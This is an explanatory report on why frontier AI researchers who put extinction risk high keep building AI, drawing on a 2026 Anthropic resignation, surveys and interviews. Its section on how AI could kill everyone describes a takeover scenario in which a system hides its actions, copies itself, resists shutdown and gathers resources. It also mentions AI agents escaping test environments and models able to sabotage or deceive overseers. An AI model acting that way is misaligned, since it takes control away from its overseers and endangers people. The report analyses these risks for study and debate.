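# Why AI researchers who rate extinction risk as high still work on frontier AI

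## What is the puzzle, and who are the people in it?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their leaders and researchers think that AI systems more powerful than today's might kill everyone, and some put the chance above one in ten. They keep building the systems anyway. Outsiders often conclude that they must be lying about the risk or indifferent to it. This report examines the reasons the researchers themselves give.

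The belief has been public for years. In May 2023 the chief executives of all three companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement was too short to explain why these executives would keep building the technology they were warning about. The general public only began asking why in September 2026, when a little-known researcher quit his job.

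### The resignation and the replies

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician by training, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, most of them at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of making an AI model, in which engineers feed it huge amounts of text, images and code. Will DePue, a former colleague, said in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else would then teach it how to behave. So Coxon's job was to make models more powerful, while other people worked on making them safer.

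In his thread, which *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced at length, Coxon accused both employers of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He anticipated the question of why people who believe this are still building it, and gave a different answer for each company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they must reach superintelligence first, despite the risk.

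Only the second answer describes a real puzzle, because someone who has never taken in the danger has no conflict between belief and conduct. The Anthropic staff in Coxon's account do have that conflict, and they resolve it with an argument about rivals. Coxon is one person generalising about two companies, one of which he knew for four months, so his contrast is better treated as an informed impression than as a finding.

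He was also milder in interviews than in the thread. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to. He added that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China sometimes helped people there justify pushing ahead. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his *Wall Street Journal* interview, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. His complaint was much more about the situation the companies are in than about anyone's bad faith. He left thinking that no company could responsibly develop AI of broadly superhuman ability unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together.

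People had resigned from AI companies with warnings before, but this case was unusual because colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic; alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

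Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He also reported that concern tends to rise with seniority. His own reason for working at Anthropic is that he hopes his safety research will make extinction-level outcomes less likely. A company's appeal to the race and an employee's appeal to the good their own work does are separate justifications, and one could be sound even if the other is not.

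Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap, not hypocrisy. In her account, everyone seems to believe in the danger, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. She thinks Coxon and Hubinger faced the same argument, and one found it a good enough reason to keep working while the other did not. This fits what the two men wrote. But calling the situation a trap assumes that a lab that stopped would make things worse, which is disputed.

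The thread passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared that with about 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, and about one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg pointed out that the larger audience is not evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible than theirs, because people copy each other's alarm whether or not it is justified.

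Some critics suspect the labs of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations or to invite regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. The history counts against this as a full explanation. David Krueger, an AI researcher, called the idea of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false" in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca, because the worry is decades old and predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, likewise traced such writing by AI researchers to the mid-2000s. This history shows that the belief did not begin as marketing for those companies, but not that any particular executive is sincere today. Krueger allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Coxon said that executives do the opposite, toning the fear down for the press and expressing it in private.

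### How AI could kill everyone

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. The usual account of how someone might build one goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whom *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, quotes at length. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research that produces their more capable successors. Good predicted that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they ever need to make, provided it was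 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fear is that people would lose control of a very capable AI system. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research, and their abilities grow faster than people can study them. Developers cannot write goals into a model the way they write rules into ordinary software, so sooner or later a very capable system pursues something they did not intend. Being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal, so it hides what it is doing, copies itself and resists being switched off. It gains money, weapons or control of infrastructure until nobody can stop it. People then die because they are in its way, even if it bears them no malice. *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* likewise says that humans could go extinct simply as an impediment to a superintelligence's goals.

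Every step in that argument is open to doubt, and the last ones are the vaguest. Hubinger did not spell out how he thought AI would attack humanity, as BBC News noted in a report that Nairobi Law Monthly reprinted. The step about goals has the most support, since the people responsible for AI's goals concede it. Marks wrote that current methods can nudge a model towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align it. Insofar as there is a plan, he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment work that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. This plan relies on AI building better AI, which is the source of danger in the argument.

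The chain also concerns future systems. Hubinger wrote, as quoted by Gaydio, that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was instead worried about AI building a smarter version of itself, which was happening faster than expected. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, concealing their actions and evading oversight. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) also found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models of summer 2025 would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments, Anthropic still rated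 the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that automates research as low, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

The puzzle is why anyone who accepts the argument above would help to build the successors to today's chatbots. It is not why the researchers don't switch off the current ones, since they believe those will not kill the people who use them.

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a personal estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but they do not all mean the same catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25%, it was for things going "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported, which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Some people also include disasters in which humans use AI to make biological weapons without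 losing control of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, has estimated it at 10% to 20% but calls all such figures gut feeling. The puzzle remains despite this imprecision, because even a researcher who puts the risk at 2% would need to explain why they work on frontier AI.

### Who has something to explain

Capabilities researchers make AI systems more powerful, and those who fear extinction are the hardest to explain because they contribute most directly to what they fear. Coxon was a capabilities researcher for three years. The Hindustan Times profile reports that a friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining, arguing that it could be dangerous for the world, but did not persuade him. He worried about superintelligence but assumed that governments would coordinate to slow things down if necessary. That prediction gave him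 a reason of sorts to continue, and he quit after he stopped trusting it.

Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Marks can say that their work reduces the danger. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, said in September 2026 that "most people could die" while announcing that he was joining OpenAI to reduce the risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). That choice makes sense if safety work is separate from capabilities work. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that much of it is not, and that well-meant alignment research speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. A model that reliably does what its users ask is also a better product, and its revenue pays for training the next model, so a job title in safety is limited evidence that someone's work reduces the risk.

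Executives decide how fast a company moves and what it trains. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said there is a non-zero chance that AI could kill everyone and has urged the field to slow down, but cites international competition as the obstacle. "We are in a race" is a weaker excuse from an executive than from a junior engineer, because the executive helps set the conditions the engineer works under.

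Other staff do not share the fear. Some have thought about it and disagree, as do some people outside the labs. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that it is rational to assume people will solve the problem of an unfriendly superintelligence. Staff who think this way may be mistaken, but they are not inconsistent, so the question of how they live with themselves does not apply to them. The people Coxon described at OpenAI are harder to classify, because someone can agree that a risk exists and never consider it when making decisions. It matters a great deal how many of a lab's staff belong to each group, but surveys provide only rough estimates.

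Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in June 2026, wrote that many people in the field think their own work could kill every human being, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*. His description matches Hubinger's almost exactly, so beliefs about the danger do not by themselves determine whether a researcher leaves.

### Justification, motive and excuse

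"Why do they do it?" can mean three different things, and much of the argument about AI researchers goes wrong because people confuse them.

A driver who breaks the speed limit to rush a bleeding passenger to hospital has a justification, which is a reason that makes the act right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. If she speeds because her speedometer is broken, she has an excuse. She still should not have driven that fast, but she is less to blame. If she speeds simply because she enjoys it, she has a motive, which explains what she did but does not defend it.

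What motivates someone to act can differ from what justifies the act. A driver rushing a bleeding passenger to hospital may also love driving fast, but her enjoyment doesn't make the trip wrong. Similarly, a researcher might stay for the salary even though the argument about the race is sound, or sincerely believe that argument even though it is bad. So we can't refute lab staff's defence of their work by showing that they are well paid, or prove that the defence is what motivates them by showing that it is valid.

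Marks's one-sentence explanation contains both a motive and a candidate justification. Commercial incentives are the motive. The belief about less careful rivals is the candidate justification, and it succeeds only if the belief is true and is enough to justify the risk. Coxon attributed the phrase "it's happening anyway" to colleagues who keep their heads down. It can mean that one person's leaving would change nothing, so staying does no harm, which is an attempted justification. It can also mean that the speaker could not have prevented the outcome and should not be blamed for it, which is an excuse.

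The distinction between a justification and an excuse affects whether building frontier AI could ever become shameful. Professional stigma is a loss of standing among one's peers for doing work that the profession regards as disgraceful. If colleagues accept a justification for building frontier AI, they have no reason to stigmatize those who do it. An excuse protects people much less, because it defends the person while conceding that the work is wrong, and it can stop applying. Ignorance is a common excuse, but nobody who has publicly put the chance of extinction above 10% can plead it. A taboo is stronger than stigma because it is a norm so firm that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the benefits. People who still weigh benefits against dangers, project by project, do not yet have a taboo.

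People outside the labs have already begun to condemn these researchers, including some who do not believe in the danger. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He still condemned the Anthropic researchers in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, because they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction and show no interest in stopping. On his view, holding that belief is enough to make their conduct wrong, whether or not the belief is true. He left out the reason they give, that others would build it less safely, and guessed instead that they were driven by a quasi-religious ideology of technological salvation. Even if he is right about their motive, that does not answer their justification. Inside the industry, Amodei responded quite differently. He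 said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed with him, and he went on running the company Coxon had left.

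## How high do AI researchers and lab staff put the risk?

The typical AI researcher who answers surveys puts the chance of an extinction-level AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%, though answers range from almost zero to near certainty. Frontier lab staff are probably under-represented among the respondents, so these figures are a weak guide to what Hubinger's and Marks's colleagues believe.

### The AI Impacts surveys

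AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with mostly the same questions each time. The 2022 survey had about 700 respondents, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They divided 100% probability among five possible outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome a 5% chance.

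The next wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was four times as large, with 2,778 respondents who had published in six top venues. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave many questions to only a random subset of them. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026), who reused the question in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 1,321 researchers answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

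In an AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 5% chance to a range of outcomes that included both human extinction and humans surviving but permanently losing control of their future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted that headlines in January 2024 described this figure as the chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The mean is three times the median because a minority of respondents are extremely worried. Suppose ten researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%. These invented answers have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as in the survey, and the two highest account for more than two-thirds of the total. The mean therefore mostly reflects the views of the most worried respondents, though the median leaves out how worried they are.

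AI Impacts ran the latest wave of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

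The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, so researchers did not become twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate the AI agents' escapes of summer 2026.

Many respondents who see a substantial risk do not want AI development to slow down. AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a slower pace, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one. Fearing AI while continuing to build it may therefore be common well beyond the labs.

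### How far to trust the numbers

In the 2023 wave of the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean estimate of 14.4% when the question covered only the next 100 years and 16.2% when it had no deadline.

Wording affected answers about dates even more. Grace and her co-authors asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. Since rephrasing a question can double the answer, the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk estimate should not carry much weight.

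Non-response is a bigger worry. In the 2024 wave, roughly 760 people gave a figure of 10% or more, which is under 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to, and nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think. A low response rate biases the result only if people's views on the risk affect whether they reply, and most of the questionnaire covers other topics, such as when AI will be able to fold laundry or write a hit song. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

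Still, self-selection can have a huge effect. Kestin and Soares asked nearly the same question of the audience at a Harvard talk about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. Part of the gap with the AI researchers comes from the question's wording, which told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But much of it surely comes from who chose to attend.

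Experts have no consensus on a number. In the 2024 wave, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, from which Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. But about three-quarters gave at least 1%, and a 1% chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone is far more risk than engineers would accept in a bridge.

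### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Estimates may differ partly because many AI researchers have never studied the arguments about extinction. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. About a sixth of the respondents worked in industry and fewer than a tenth were AI safety researchers.

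Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least about a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a researcher can think that colleagues should pay attention to a risk of one in a thousand. So the 77% figure doesn't measure how many expect a disaster.

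The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always turn off. Others saw it as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group knew less about safety research. In the whole sample, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This basic idea in the field predicts that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because those things help with almost any goal.

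Field suggests that unfamiliarity with these ideas makes researchers less concerned. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because AI safety researchers know their field's vocabulary, and many presumably chose the field because they were already worried. Including them would produce a correlation between knowledge and worry even if the arguments had never changed anyone's mind.

Kestin and Soares compared people's risk estimates before and after a talk, though only on one evening and with a self-selected audience. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave about the same estimates as newcomers. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. So the case for extinction can alarm people who are new to it, but this experiment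 gives no reason to think that long familiarity makes people more worried.

### What lab staff and other prominent people say

AI Impacts surveyed people who had published papers, and frontier labs have been publishing less at the venues it drew them from. The survey team thinks lab researchers are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. Neither AI Impacts' sample nor Field's is representative of lab employees, so we can't use either to estimate what share of Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff put the risk above 10%.

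Instead, we have statements by individuals. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with twelve current and former lab employees in September 2026. SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, notes that the twelve are not a representative group either. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects estimates by lab researchers, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes what Hinton told the BBC. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* stresses that Hubinger's figure is his own and not Anthropic's.

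| Who | Date | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By August 2025 | 10–30% | "Doom", with no single definition | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans within a decade | International Business Times |
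| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade | Financial Express |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | September 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction, no time limit stated | *Will AI kill us all* |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all* |
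| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | By August 2025 | Under 0.01% | "Doom", with no single definition | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

These figures are for different outcomes, so it would be a mistake to use them to rank people by how worried they are. Williams's 70% also assumes that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown, and his estimate without that assumption could be much lower. Second-hand lists add further errors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives Hinton's estimate as 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum*, from about the same time, gives 10% to 20%.

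Some reports even mix extinction with much smaller disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* put Hinton's 10% next to a survey in which more than 270 experts also gave figures of around 10%. That survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A severe cyberattack could cost that much without killing anyone.

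Two of the statements bear on Coxon's claim that many people at OpenAI have not taken the stakes to heart. The highest figure in the table comes from an OpenAI employee. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI researcher, called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Two people are too few to refute Coxon's claim, but some OpenAI staff clearly have the same conflict between belief and conduct that Coxon saw at Anthropic.

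Marks's remark that concern tends to rise with seniority is harder to check. The named estimates cannot confirm it, because journalists seek out senior people and rarely ask junior engineers for a number. If he is right, it is even harder to explain why worried researchers still work on frontier AI, because the most worried people would also have the most say over what the labs build.

Senior staff may be more worried because they see alarming results first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead to recursive self-improvement. But hiring could also explain the pattern. A company that began as a small group of people worried about AI, then grew by recruiting ordinary engineers, would have more worried people at the top even if nobody's views changed. Marks's remark is best treated as an insider's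 impression.

### Is the fear marketing?

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of Palisade's interviewees, addressed the suspicion that the fear is a sales pitch by encouraging viewers to be wary of what she said, since a lab pays her.

Krueger's reply that the worry predates the companies is easy to check. Early in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in an essay that a machine indifferent to humans might pursue some other goal in a way that "wipes us out". In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts about the risks they saw in machines with human-level intelligence or above, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They noted that some people dismissed the subject as science fiction, so there was little to gain from raising it.

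People have also given up good jobs over the risk. Common Dreams reports that Jonathan Richard Schwarz, a senior research scientist, left Google DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Employees who were exaggerating the danger to raise their employer's value would have no reason to quit and turn down such offers. Resignations are good evidence that the people who resign are sincere, but they are weaker evidence about those who stay and hardly any evidence about executives.

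Field also found no sign that people in industry express more fear than academics do, as we might expect if the fear were a sales pitch. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, industry respondents averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. Only about 18 people in the sample worked in industry, and they may not have worked at frontier labs, so this evidence is limited. The results also suggest a different conflict of interest, because safety researchers are by far the most worried group and their jobs depend on other people taking the risk seriously.

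Sceptics have better evidence when they argue that the fear is sincere but unusual. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the risk of AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. These results are compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because people can think extinction is possible and still worry more about harms they consider more likely. But the results suggest that researchers who talk mainly about extinction are not typical of their field.

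The researchers may also be sincere but wrong. People who already feared AI had a special reason to join a lab with a reputation for safety, where they work among colleagues who share the fear. If ten of them each put the risk above 10%, they have not reached that figure independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent estimates would be.

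## What reasons do they give, and how good is the evidence?

Several people have asked these researchers why they stay, but nobody seems to have asked a random sample of frontier lab staff. The interviews therefore show which reasons researchers give, but are a poor guide to how common each reason is.

### Who interviewed whom

The most carefully chosen sample is also the oldest. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about AI and its future, especially the risks from advanced systems. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and took the other five on recommendation. Of the 97, 83 agreed to share anonymized transcripts. Gates finished the interviews months before ChatGPT came out and, like AI Impacts, drew on conference authors rather than lab staff, so the transcripts can't show how today's lab staff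 justify their jobs. They are still a useful record of what the wider field thought about the risk before it became front-page news.

Two years later, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reported interviews with specialists in AI safety. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. The interviewer also asked which research would reduce the risk most, whether it could backfire, and what mistakes the community had made. The answers bear on the claim that safety work helps, which Marks and others rely on when they explain why they work at a lab. But the answers don't establish that a lab is the right place to do that work.

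The *From Inside* videos, which Palisade Research released in September 2026, directly address the question of staying. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania, it acknowledges that the people who agreed were mainly those with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and initially published 12. The only interviewee from Anthropic among those 12 is Jeffrey Ladish, who has left, so the first videos include no current employee of the company whose staff, by Coxon's account, feel the conflict most sharply. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon, so it is not neutral.

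Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, an Italian report on the series, notes that the interviewees describe the danger well but have no common solution. They also disagree about whether to stay at the AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that his leaving would not stop the companies from building these systems. Ladish left because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, another interviewee, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much this is a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally.

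On 5 October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A Chinese blogger, 不懂经 (2026), summarised them at length in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. The eight left in different years, and not all of them left because of extinction risk. Some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. On the blogger's reading, they had known about the risk all along, and some had joined because of it, but they lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Their accounts are useful because they once found the reasons for working at a lab good enough.

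Jeff Wu, one of the eight, spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on keeping smarter-than-human AI systems under human control. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. In his account, OpenAI stressed the huge benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks. He says Anthropic stressed the risks and needed a story in which its competitors were evil. In that story, OpenAI and China were irresponsible, so Anthropic had to push the race forward. Coxon drew a similar contrast, but Wu knew OpenAI for much longer.

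Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, had also been talking to people at Anthropic since its founding. He kept hearing that the company planned to gain a great deal of power and influence, then use its power and credibility for good, for example by pushing for sensible regulation. He likens this to running up a moral debt, because the company gains its power by advancing the technology it says is dangerous.

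An Axios report of November 2026 gives more recent views from inside the labs, based on more than two dozen anonymous interviews about disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders Over AI Safety*, describes the sources as people familiar with the disputes, and Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) calls them employees. Readers can't tell from either description what jobs the sources do. Some researchers reportedly believe that people will always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it becomes, while others want all training of new models to stop.

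Qureshi describes how the journalist Jasmine Sun collected her material at Silicon Valley parties and conferences and in off-the-record interviews. Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that many lab staff expect technology to bring longer and happier lives and will accept some risk to get there. She was more disturbed by how many of them think the path of technology is already set, an attitude she summed up as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it."

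### Seven reasons from 2023

Daniel Eth responded to the confusion over the 2023 extinction statement with a blog post for lay readers, *Given Extinction Worries, Why Don’t AI Researchers Quit?*, which listed seven reasons without defending or criticising the people who hold them. Several concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to Eth, researchers may believe that:

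1. their own research is not risky;
2. AGI is inevitable, and more likely to go well if they are involved;
3. AGI is far enough off that they can keep working on AI for now;
4. science is worth pursuing for its own sake;
5. the benefits of AGI outweigh even the risk of extinction;
6. AI reduces the overall risk of a global catastrophe by reducing other dangers;
7. AGI is worth building even if it does cause extinction.

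The belief that AGI is far off has held up worst. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" when the company announced its Astra model in September 2026. Researchers warned the same month that AGI could arrive in as little as three years. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slowed down.

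These forecasts may be wrong, and a researcher who rejects them can still say that there is plenty of time. Hubinger and anyone who agrees with him can't say that, because his estimate is for the next decade. Coxon also came to see the danger as closer. He told New York Magazine that by the time he left, he was frightened of the models Anthropic was about to train, or if not those, the generation after them.

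The claim that AGI is inevitable has weakened as well. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all called for slower development of increasingly capable systems, so they must think a slowdown is possible. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives now say they can't safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. That claim is about what one company can do, and it could stop being true as soon as the companies reached an agreement they all trusted.

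The belief that one's own research is harmless was more plausible for the average conference author than for someone training frontier models. Safety researchers now make the stronger claim that their work reduces the danger. The last reason on Eth's list seems to be rare. Sun described one man who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrives, but she did not think his view was common inside the labs.

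Eth's list omits confidence that the labs will cope. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi says that much of Anthropic believes the company will "muddle through" because it is better run than its rivals and all the problems are ordinary ones. He is a critic and makes the view sound foolish, but Wright reports similar confidence among some researchers. The view is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

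### The reasons compared

The table combines Eth's list with what researchers have said since. Where the evidence is one person's description of others, the table names the person who gave the description.

| Reason | Who gives it | Offered as | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| My work makes extinction less likely | Safety researchers (Marks, Nanda) | Justification | The work reduces the danger by more than it speeds up capabilities |
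| Less careful rivals would build it first | Anthropic staff, as described by a capabilities researcher (Coxon) and a safety researcher (Wu) | Justification | Rivals are close behind and would do more harm |
| We can't safely slow down alone | Executives, according to Axios | Justification or excuse | Others would carry on if one company stopped |
| We need power now to do good later | People at OpenAI and Anthropic, as described by a governance researcher (Kokotajlo) | Justification | The company will use its influence for restraint, and in time |
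| They will build it whether or not I leave | A safety researcher (Nanda); lab staff in general, according to Sun | Justification or excuse | The lab would do much the same without that person |
| The benefits are worth the risk | OpenAI, as described by Wu; lab staff in general, according to Sun | Justification | The benefits are large enough, and waiting would not bring them more safely |
| Governments will slow things down if necessary | A capabilities researcher (Coxon, before he quit) | Justification | Governments see the danger and act in time |
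| We will manage | Anthropic staff, according to thezvi; some researchers, according to Wright | Justification | People can control superintelligence with ordinary engineering |
| Science is worth doing for its own sake | Researchers in general, on Eth's list | Motive, sometimes justification | As a motive, nothing; as a justification, that knowledge is worth the danger |
| I feel less helpless inside | A capabilities researcher (Coxon) | Motive | Nothing |
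| The company has commercial incentives | A safety researcher (Marks), about developers | Motive | Nothing |

Most of the justifications depend on predictions about people and institutions, such as what rivals would build, whether governments would act, and how a lab would replace someone who left. Knowing how to train a model gives researchers no special insight into these matters. Interviews can't test the predictions, because even if a hundred researchers said their rivals were less careful, they could all be wrong.

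According to the summary of the New York Magazine interviews, Coxon had counted on governments to coordinate, but decided to leave after discussing the coming year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. He recalled that some people in those discussions no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, let alone international cooperation.

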